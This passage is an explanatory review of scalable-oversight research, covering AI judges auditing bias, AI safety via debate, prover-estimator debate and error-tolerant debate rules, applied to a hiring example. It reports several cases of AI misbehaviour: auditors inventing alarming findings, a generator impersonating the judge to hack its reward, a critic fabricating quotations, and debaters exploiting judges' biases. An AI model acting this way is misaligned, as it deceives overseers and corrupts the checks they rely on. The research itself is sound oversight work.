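Even the judge with a 5% false-positive rate would save people a lot of time. At a minute per output, they would need about 96 hours to read the 5,750 flagged outputs, compared with nearly 1,700 hours to read everything. If they instead read 5,750 outputs at random, they would expect to see only about 58 biased ones. But people reviewing the flagged outputs must still correctly reject thousands of false alarms, and some may accept a mistaken flag, as people in Recchia's experiments accepted wrong answers.

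Developers can also cause more false alarms by rewarding an auditor for finding trouble. Rosu and Wang trained AI auditors to investigate models with hidden behaviours. When they rewarded each investigation separately, the auditors learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established. Comparing pairs of investigations worked better, but the researchers also had to include models with no hidden behaviours to keep false alarms rare.

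Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are unsuitable where it is essential to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common a problem is. That estimate needs a correction for errors. In the example, the judge flags 5.75% of outputs although only 1% are biased. An auditor who knows both error rates can recover the true share:

(0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01.

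However, the answer is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the rate is 6% but the auditor still assumes 5%, the judge will flag 6.74% of outputs and the auditor will estimate that 2.3% are biased, more than twice the true share. Typos could easily cause an error of that size with a weak judge. If typos were more common in text about one group, the judge's results could show a difference between groups that does not exist.

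### Bias that no single output contains

AI judges are most useful for bias that people miss because nobody reads the output. In the earlier example of ten slurs in a million replies, a judge that caught nine and wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would leave people about 109 replies to read. With a false-positive rate of 5%, people would have to find the same nine among about 50,000 false alarms. Slurs are fairly easy to define, so a low false-positive rate is realistic for them. Subtle stereotypes will require more human checking.

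A judge can grade every output correctly and still not reveal bias that appears only when many outputs are compared. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) compared 21 models' answers to ordinary questions with their answers to versions that mentioned a disability. One ordinary question was how parents can support their children's education at home, and the other version was about children with vision impairments. An AI judge scored the answers for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. Depending on the model, 23% to 57% of the questions that mentioned a disability received an answer that scored at least 5% lower than the answer to the ordinary version.

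Some faults were visible in a single answer, such as suggesting wheelchair access for a blind person. But a slightly vague answer looks biased only when compared with the better answer another person received. The percentages are too high as a measure of bias because they include lower scores without subtracting higher ones, and some of the questions about disability may have been harder. Even so, Panda and colleagues could find a difference only by comparing the judge's scores.

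When auditors measure bias by comparing an AI judge's scores, the judge's own errors affect the result. In *From Individuals to Interactions*, Xu and Wang (2025) had six models write stories about a man and a woman, then asked AI judges which character had higher status. GPT-4o gave women higher status more often than men, by 13 percentage points in one judge's ratings and 25 in another's. For two of the six models, the judges disagreed about which gender the same stories favoured. An auditor who used only one judge could therefore have reported a clear gender gap that the other judge's ratings contradicted.

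A judge offers the least protection against biases it shares with the reviewers. If the hiring company's instructions are to reward "professional" writing, the judge will mark down the same applicants as the reviewers, even if it has no prejudices of its own. Its critiques would give the reviewers more reasons to keep their standard, and it could apply that standard to every application the company receives.

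## How debate between AI systems works

In a debate, one AI system gives an AI judge an explanation, and a second is rewarded for persuading the judge that the first is wrong. A judge working alone would have little reason to doubt a plausible explanation. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided.

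### The rules

Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most useful true information. Only one system can win, so neither gains by leaving the other's false statements unchallenged.

In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The Bali debater replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to settle one narrow factual point instead of comparing everything about the two places. A debater that switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because it has conceded that its first answer was not the best.

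A debate follows only one line of argument out of a vast number, so it is informative only if both sides use their best arguments. Irving and colleagues compare it to the board game Go. A beginner can't evaluate a professional's move but can see who wins the game, and the result is some evidence about which moves were good.

Debate is mainly a training method. After training, developers can use the system's opening answer without holding a debate. Proponents hope that a system trained against strong objections will give answers that can withstand them.

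Debate relies on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater defending a false answer has to support every part of it, while the opponent can choose where to look and needs to find only one flaw. Suppose a debater overstates how many prime numbers there are below a million. It must also say how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent picks out a wrong one. The debater then has to divide that half in the same way. After about 20 divisions a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge therefore has to do only some addition and one primality test, instead of a million tests.

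Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting. They ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. When competing AI systems chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### What the complexity theory establishes

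The case for debate also draws on complexity theory, which studies how much time or memory different problems require. Suppose a judge follows a fixed procedure and works in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the judge answers questions alone, it can solve only problems in the class P. If an AI system proposes an answer and the judge only has to check it, the judge can handle the larger class NP. Checking a completed sudoku, for instance, is much easier than solving one.

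Debate adds an opponent's reply, y. The first debater can guarantee a win if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is some statement x that H will accept whatever the opponent says in reply. Further rounds make the formula longer. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

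The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that H never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy. The theorem shows that a judge with little time could, in principle, supervise systems that solve far harder problems than the judge could solve alone. It does not show that people judge debates reliably, that training will produce the best arguments, or that a question such as whether a hiring standard is fair can be reduced to steps a fixed procedure could check.

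### Obfuscated arguments

In the example about primes, the opponent always knows which half of the range contains the error, but real opponents may not. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can find the flaw, even if both sides know there is one. This happened in experiments as early as 2020.

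Suppose a debater claims that a program is safe because each of its 1,000 parts is safe. The opponent has good reason to think that one part is faulty but can't work out which. If it has to name one, a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If the guess is wrong, the judge examines a sound part and gives the win to the dishonest debater.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the opponent's job. Their prover still breaks the claim into parts, but the opponent, now called the estimator, only has to state how likely each part is to be true. The prover must then pick a part and say whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the example, the estimator could give every part a 99.9% chance of being safe. If faults occur independently, the chance that all 1,000 parts are safe is

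0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37,

which is too low for the judge to accept the program. A prover that doesn't know where the fault is cannot reliably point to a bad estimate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power than the prover has.

Some correct arguments also fail. Even if all 1,000 parts are safe, tiny doubts about each one add up to a large doubt about the whole. To be sure of winning, an honest prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change much when the estimates for its parts change slightly. The protocol rejects unstable arguments because it has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones. The definition of stability is hard to get right. A mistake in it invalidated the main theorem in an earlier version of the paper, and the July 2026 version corrects that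 mistake.

### Training a model through debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler form of debate at Google DeepMind to see whether an opponent reduces judge hacking. In judge hacking, a model gets high scores by exploiting a judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

The researchers trained one model, comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play two roles, generator and critic. The generator wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and the critic wrote a short argument against it. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and judged whether the generator's final answer was correct. The researchers never updated this judge, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge, as a new AI system might overtake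 the older one that supervises it.

The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each exchange. The generator's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, so one role could gain only at the other's expense. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the generator, for example, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

Kenton and colleagues knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except when they rewarded one model according to the verified answers to get a rough upper limit. They also trained models on the judge's verdicts alone, without a critic, which is ordinary AI feedback. The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on problems outside the training set.

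| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed a little under half of the gap between AI feedback and verified answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

A gain of two percentage points is modest. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

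Training with and without a critic differed more after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the generator's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak and this impersonation did not appear. Stable accuracy matters for tasks without an answer key, because developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

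Slower learning may explain some of the stability. For the debate runs, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only about half of each training batch to improve solutions, so the generator had less opportunity to learn how to exploit the judge. But slower learning doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why debate kept the judge accurate.

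The researchers also told the generator to give wrong answers, to see whether debate could overcome bad intentions. It complied at first, but soon learned in training to ignore the instruction, because correct solutions won more often. Training without a critic also overcame the instruction, but the judge stayed more accurate when there was a critic. A model that acquired a harmful goal during training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

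### Critics that exploit the judge

These results depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers solved this by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

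Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for length in the 21 AI judges they tested. DeepMind used different judges and tasks, but its result suggests that an ordinary test of a judge may not show how it will perform once another system is training against it.

However, a short limit may not leave the critic enough room to explain a subtle error. It also did not make the critic honest. The critic's default instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for verdicts against the generator. It often conceded that a solution was right early in training but rarely did by the end. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also objected to trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis.

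The critic became worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. It invented quotations from the generator's solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply to the critique raised accuracy to nearly the level reached with the normal judge. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference.

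Wells and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in another experiment on mathematics. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator in that experiment became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking grew worse during training. Kenton and colleagues think their own result differed partly because Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of the problems, so they had to handicap it by restricting its reasoning.

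Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a misleading critic. They compare it to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty, and after training they keep only the generator. This makes sense for training a better generator, but it is less helpful to an overseer looking for social bias, who needs to know whether a particular objection is true. A critic that accused the hiring company's model of discrimination in every case might make the model more careful, but reviewers couldn't use its accusations to decide which applicants the model had treated unfairly.

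An honest critic may also fail. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, even if that meant supporting the generator, but the critic improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded it for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, it learned to do so reasonably well. The critic could therefore learn to recognise mistakes but had much more trouble convincing the judge.

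### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates when debate improves a judge's verdicts, using existing models without further training. A strong model, the proposer, gave a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A copy of the same model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

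In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argues for its answer unopposed. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table also shows how many of the problems each model could solve by itself.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Proposer alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate, in points |
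|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

Among the changes in the table, only the gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. A simpler prompt cut the Qwen gain to 7.3 points. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, debate reduced these approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points without making the judges reject many more correct solutions.

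Elasky and colleagues find that debate helped when two conditions held. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims for itself. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked solutions much less often once it had a critic, relying on the critic's opinion instead. The judge's ability to solve the problems does not explain the pattern. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight but benefited greatly from a critic, while gpt-oss-20B solved most of its problems and hardly benefited.

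Elasky and colleagues regard this explanation as a hypothesis because they have only five pairings. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability could be the real cause. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later paper by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that adds mathematics problems, describes the result as a threshold effect in which debate helps once the judge is capable enough.

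Judges did about as well after reading only the solution and the critic's opening statement as they did after further rounds of argument. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge did benefit from the generator's reply, perhaps because the critic had learned to bluff in training and the generator could expose some of the bluffs. A single critique may be enough for a company that wants a second opinion from an untrained critic.

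### Whether debate can keep pace with stronger systems

The judges in these experiments were somewhat weaker than the systems they oversaw, but people may one day have to oversee systems far more capable than they are. Engels and colleagues (2025), cited by Elasky and colleagues, compared four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger system. The overseer succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four contests as the stronger system's advantage grew.

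Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed publicly about "superalignment", the task of making AI far more capable than people act as intended, in a 90-minute conference discussion in August 2026. gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, records Yudkowsky's view that the task is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving, now chief scientist at an organisation called Resolution, signalled strong disagreement, but he also told 80,000 Hours in an interview that now is the right time to slow down AI development. The two seem to differ more about whether the problem is solvable than about whether it is urgent. Results from competition mathematics cannot settle whether it is solvable, because an overseer facing a vastly more capable system could fail in ways that a slightly weaker judge does not.

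### The evidence a debate about hiring would need

All these experiments used tasks with checkable answers because the researchers needed to know when the judge was wrong. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive. For such tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring success with a more powerful AI judge that takes no part in the training. With social bias, the more powerful judge could have the same prejudice as the weaker one.

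Irving and colleagues give "Should we interview Eve?" as a sample debate question, with her résumé and links to her past work as evidence. They say debaters must not be able to falsify the evidence they reveal. Two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody shows the coin.

Suppose one debater claims that the hiring company's model rejected an applicant because of her ethnicity, and the other claims that it rejected her because she had too little experience. The judge would need the original application, the job description and the hiring criteria, in a form that neither debater could alter. Otherwise a debater could invent quotations, as the critic in the DeepMind experiment did. The model's own explanation would not settle the dispute, because the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested seldom mentioned the attributes that influenced their decisions.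 Running the same application through the model many times with only the name changed would be more useful.

To argue about a gap of 50% to 46% between two groups, the debaters would need each applicant's group, qualifications and outcome. They could dispute the totals by repeatedly dividing the list in half, as in the example about primes, but a computer could simply count them. A critic would be more useful for choosing what to compare. It might point out a low rate for women from one ethnic group. The other debater could reply that those women were less qualified, and the judge would then need a measure of qualification that does not depend on the model's scores.

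The standard of "professional" writing would be the hardest to debate, because the reviewers could justify any gap between groups by saying that the job requires such writing. To test that claim, the judge would need evidence that people who write this way do the job better, such as performance records for employees hired with and without the standard. If the records are ratings from managers who also value "professional" writing, they could support the standard even if it has nothing to do with the work.

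## Debate when the judge is biased

A debater can expose a false claim and still lose if the judge already believes it. Irving and colleagues raised this worry when they first proposed debate. People are prone to belief bias, a tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits their beliefs rather than whether its reasoning is valid.

A debate follows only one line of argument, so it may never reach the belief that biases the judge. Suppose both debaters know that applicants who write informally do the job as well as anyone else, but the judge does not believe it. The debaters have little reason to argue about a point they agree on, so they argue about something else, and the judge weighs every statement against a false assumption that nobody has challenged.

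Irving and colleagues list several possible remedies. A majority vote of several people may be better than one person's verdict. Some people are less prone to belief bias than others, so developers could test judges and give the better ones more weight. Instructions may help, since people can score higher on science tests when they think about what is known instead of what they believe. Training or practice might also help. If none of these work, it may be enough to know which questions people cannot judge confidently.

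Most of these remedies need a way to recognise a good judge. Irving and colleagues suggest comparing each judge's verdicts with a stronger signal, such as a majority vote. This works for scattered mistakes, but if most judges share a prejudice, the comparison will make an unprejudiced judge look unreliable. Skilled debaters would also learn to influence the judge's beliefs, which helps only if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify.

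### Correcting a mistaken belief

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate with judges who had strong views about COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they chose 34 who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptical of it. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne germs than surgical ones. The researchers took the right answers from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles.

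In a debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could cite reference sources, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, one copy argued for an answer that had a 50% chance of being right. The judges completed 448 sessions of each kind and answered before and after each one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
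|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy among mainstream judges, and 4.7 points higher among sceptics, a difference that is not statistically significant. The sceptics started only about two to four points behind the mainstream judges, so their general outlook had not made them much less accurate on these claims. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of biased judges than its design suggests.

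Debate mainly helped judges keep answers that were already right. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer talked mainstream judges out of a right one about 60% of the time. Over all sessions, mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. Judging by the published figures, they corrected about 43% of their wrong answers after debate and 42% after consultancy. Among judges of both outlooks who began with a wrong answer and high confidence, a third changed to the right one after debate, compared with 42% after consultancy. That difference could be chance, but it gives no evidence that debate is better at correcting confident mistakes, which are the kind a reviewer who shares the overseen model's bias starts with.

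In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited judges who were more clearly wrong at the start. They asked 507 people about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half the participants in each condition held a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Someone who believes this will tend to get related questions wrong too, and is more likely to say that American policy on supersonic aviation supported exploratory research than that it restricted an existing market.

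Each participant judged a single question. In the main debate condition, they gave an answer, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They got 58.4% right, not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing, so it is uncertain whether a correction spreads to related beliefs.

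The debate group had more room to improve because it started below chance. When many people are guessing, a group with an unusually low first score also tends to do better the second time without any help. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, a difference like the one in their final scores would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. So the evidence that people improved after reading a debate is stronger than the evidence that debate works better than consultancy. People who read a debate still got more than two in five questions wrong.

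### AI judges with a false belief

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to AI judges. They assigned some judges no belief and told the others to adopt a general belief about the topic, which was true for half of those judges and false for the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for judges with no assigned belief and for those with a false one.

| Judge | No belief, before debate | No belief, after debate | False belief, before debate | False belief, after debate |
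|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate when it had no assigned belief and less accurate when it had a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate with debate when it had a false belief, but it still gave the wrong verdict four times in five. Debate reduced the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model with no assigned belief, from 72.3% to 47.5%, perhaps because it could not evaluate the debaters' arguments.

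An AI system told to take a point of view does not necessarily believe it. The instructions also told the judges to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues think some judges may have found the two instructions contradictory. The experiment is still fairly realistic for the hiring company, because an AI judge told to reward "professional" writing may resist any argument against that standard.

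Assigned beliefs did not cause this harm in Rahman's experiment. GPT-4o judges that imitated the human participants, including their views on COVID-19, reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o with no assigned character. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge missing information, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. Rahman's debaters could cite sources, whereas Carro's AI judges probably knew most of the relevant facts already. If this explanation is right, debate may not help much when reviewers have already seen the evidence about a group and discounted it.

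### Juries

Carro and colleagues also tested using several judges as a remedy, by combining participants' individual verdicts into group decisions after the experiment. Under majority voting, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the benefit. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

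p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Carro's individual judges were right 57.6% of the time after debate, and with p at that value the formula gives about 61%. But a vote strengthens whichever answer most members already favour, so it makes a jury less accurate when a shared prejudice leads most of them to the wrong answer. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a jury of three is right 35% of the time and a jury of seven only 29%.

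Weighting by confidence has a similar limit, since someone with a lifelong prejudice may be very sure and wrong. It helped here because participants who reported at least 75% confidence after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% of participants overall.

Human judges were no more accurate after talking to one another (62.2%) than before (63.0%). Among AI judges, the effect of discussion depended on who was on the panel. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models with different assigned demographic backgrounds, judges in the minority gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues varied the models and the backgrounds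 together, so we cannot tell from this experiment which of the two made the difference.

Pressure to agree can also turn a slight preference into a near-unanimous one. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with a model that physicists developed for magnets. Let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone picks one option to +1 if everyone picks the other. In the simplest version, the balance in the next round is

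m′ = tanh(β(Jm + h)),

where h is the lean each member would have alone, J is the pull of the other members' opinions, and β is larger when members answer less randomly. Suppose βh is 0.05. With no influence from others, 52.5% of members pick the favoured option. If βJ is 0.5, the group settles at about 55%. If βJ is 1.5, it settles at about 94%.

In a very large group the change comes abruptly when βJ passes 1, but it is more gradual in groups of the size that developers use. Okawa saw this pattern in discussions among six to ten AI agents, and found that mixing different agents or making their answers more random weakened it. The biases were a preference for American shares and a model's preference for its own writing, so whether prejudice spreads the same way is an open question. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) reports that other non-social biases grew in the first round of debate between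 AI judges and showed little sign of shrinking later.

### Debaters who play on the judge's weaknesses

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a debater sets out to exploit the judge's biases, which the debaters in the preceding experiments did not do. The researchers asked 369 people to solve a detective story after reading a debate between two AI systems. One accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Participants knew the story only from what the debaters told them.

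The researchers produced 68 debates from four stories. In 64 of them, one side used a rhetorical trick: relying on the reader's first impressions, adding length, using impressive jargon, or including a logical fallacy. The side using the trick was telling the truth half the time, which let the researchers separate the effect of the trick from the strength of the case.

The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. A side with an even chance of winning that used them would therefore win about 59% of the time. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

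Liu and colleagues kept only the debates in which a trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges and backfired with none, so their result overstates the effect of an average piece of rhetoric. But training could select tricks in a similar way, because a debater rewarded for winning will also keep whatever works. Kenton's critic, for example, learned to use bold type and capital letters.

Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side using a trick. Those participants chose that side 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. Recognising the trick may have protected them, but the researchers asked about tricks only after the verdict, so some people may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it. Participants who explained their verdicts in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on considerations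 such as motive. Liu and colleagues propose checklists that direct judges to the evidence, but have not tested them.

People were also more accurate when the truthful side spoke first, by 63% to 41%. But each story had a fixed speaking order, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories where it spoke first may have been easier to solve, so the difference may not be due to speaking order.

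Debaters can also argue for the answer that a biased judge prefers. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave four models 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, that had no agreed answer. After establishing which answer each model favoured, they described a judge who would probably disagree and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. In one case, a model that put duty above retribution faced a judge who believed in vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own.

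If both debaters can choose their answers, they may both tell a biased judge what the judge already thinks. A debater can still gain by disagreeing, but only if the judge is open to persuasion. Developers can avoid this problem by assigning the debaters opposite sides, as Rahman and colleagues did, but then one debater must argue for a false answer whenever the question has a true one.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

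We could use better judges or design debate rules that tolerate judges' errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, then at UK AISI, 2025) outlines such rules for judges who make a limited number of errors when nobody can tell where those errors are.

Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Their debate comes down to simple questions for a human judge, such as whether two applicants have equal experience. Irving assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in some distribution μ, meaning a specified mix of questions. Bob picks a rule R that marks certain questions, where R(x) = 1 means that question x is marked. He must keep within the limit

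Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. Alice wins only if her claim survives Bob's best choices.

This could work when Alice's claim is false and succeeds only because the judge gets a few questions wrong. Bob can defeat the claim by marking those questions and supplying the right answers. A true claim with plenty of separate support still succeeds even if Bob replaces good answers with bad ones, but he can defeat a true claim that depends on a small set of answers. Brown-Cohen's prover-estimator debate has a similar drawback, because it rejects true claims whose arguments are unstable.

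Bob cannot write a rule that covers every possible question, so Irving proposes freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Testing Cliff on a random sample of questions from μ shows whether Cliff rejects too many. Cliff would have to plan Bob's whole strategy in advance, which Irving admits could be very hard.

The procedure has a serious weakness when a bias concerns a small group. Suppose that μ contains a million questions, 5,000 of them about applicants from one social group, and that ε is 1%, so Bob may rewrite 10,000 answers. Bob can rewrite every answer about the group using half his allowance. If Alice claims that the hiring model treats the group unfairly, Bob changes the answers she relies on and her claim fails, even if the judge answered every question correctly. The same happens if she claims that the model treats the group fairly,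 or makes any other claim that rests on those answers.

Lowering ε to 0.1% would limit Bob to 1,000 rewrites, so a claim supported by most of the 5,000 answers could survive. The procedure would then rely on the assumption that the judge makes at most 1,000 mistakes in a million. A judge whose prejudice led to wrong answers on half the questions about the group would make 2,500 mistakes. The assumption would be false even if that judge answered every other question correctly and was right 99.75% of the time overall.

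Much depends on the choice of μ. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that come up once debaters have learned to play well, and warns that the two may be very different. In a debate about discrimination, nearly every question might concern the affected group. If μ contains only those questions, Bob can rewrite only 1% of the answers about the group. But Irving's assumption then requires the judge to be right about the group 99% of the time, and a biased judge may not be that reliable.

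Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, asked in a comment how anyone could decide what ε should be. Many questions people want to settle by debate have no known answer, so nobody can count the judge's mistakes. Irving suggested two approaches. Developers could sometimes get more accurate answers from larger, more expert teams with more time, and use these to estimate the error rate, provided they know μ. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stops being useful, then lower it slightly, though he conceded that this second option "isn't amazing".

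Neither approach deals well with prejudice. In the first, a larger team may share the smaller team's prejudice, so the two will agree and the estimated error rate will be too low. The second sets ε by how much caution developers can accept, which may not match how often judges are wrong. The hiring company might set ε to 1% because its system still handles nearly all applications well, and never notice that the system can no longer establish anything about one group.

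Dai also questioned which claims could survive Bob's rewriting. He imagined a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of all answers about programs, so Bob could rewrite every one of them. He could do the same to the answers about the social group in the example. Irving's reply dealt only with how to set ε.

### Prejudice as the subject of a debate

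Correcting a factual belief differs from correcting a prejudice. A person who thinks supersonic airliners never existed can read about Concorde and change their mind, and researchers can check the new answer against the record. A prejudice often includes factual beliefs, such as that people who write a certain way do worse work, and evidence might correct those. It may also include a view about what deserves reward, which researchers can't check against a record. Some people act on a prejudice they would sincerely deny, and winning their agreement in a debate may not change whom they hire. The professionals in Gaudeul's study knew that their AI system favoured men, but its advice still shifted their choices.

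*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "fuzzy tasks" for work that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper applies the term to AI safety research, but deciding whether a hiring standard is fair also fits the description. A blog version of the paper warns that debate may not work on such tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

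Suppose an applicant has a poor reference, a low interview score and a bad rating from a former manager. If each is twice as likely for a weak candidate as for a strong one, and the three are independent, together they favour her being weak by 8 to 1. If all three reflect the same dislike of the way she speaks and writes, they amount to one piece of evidence and favour it by only 2 to 1. A judge who treats them as independent could therefore be far too confident that she is weak, even if both debaters describe every document accurately.

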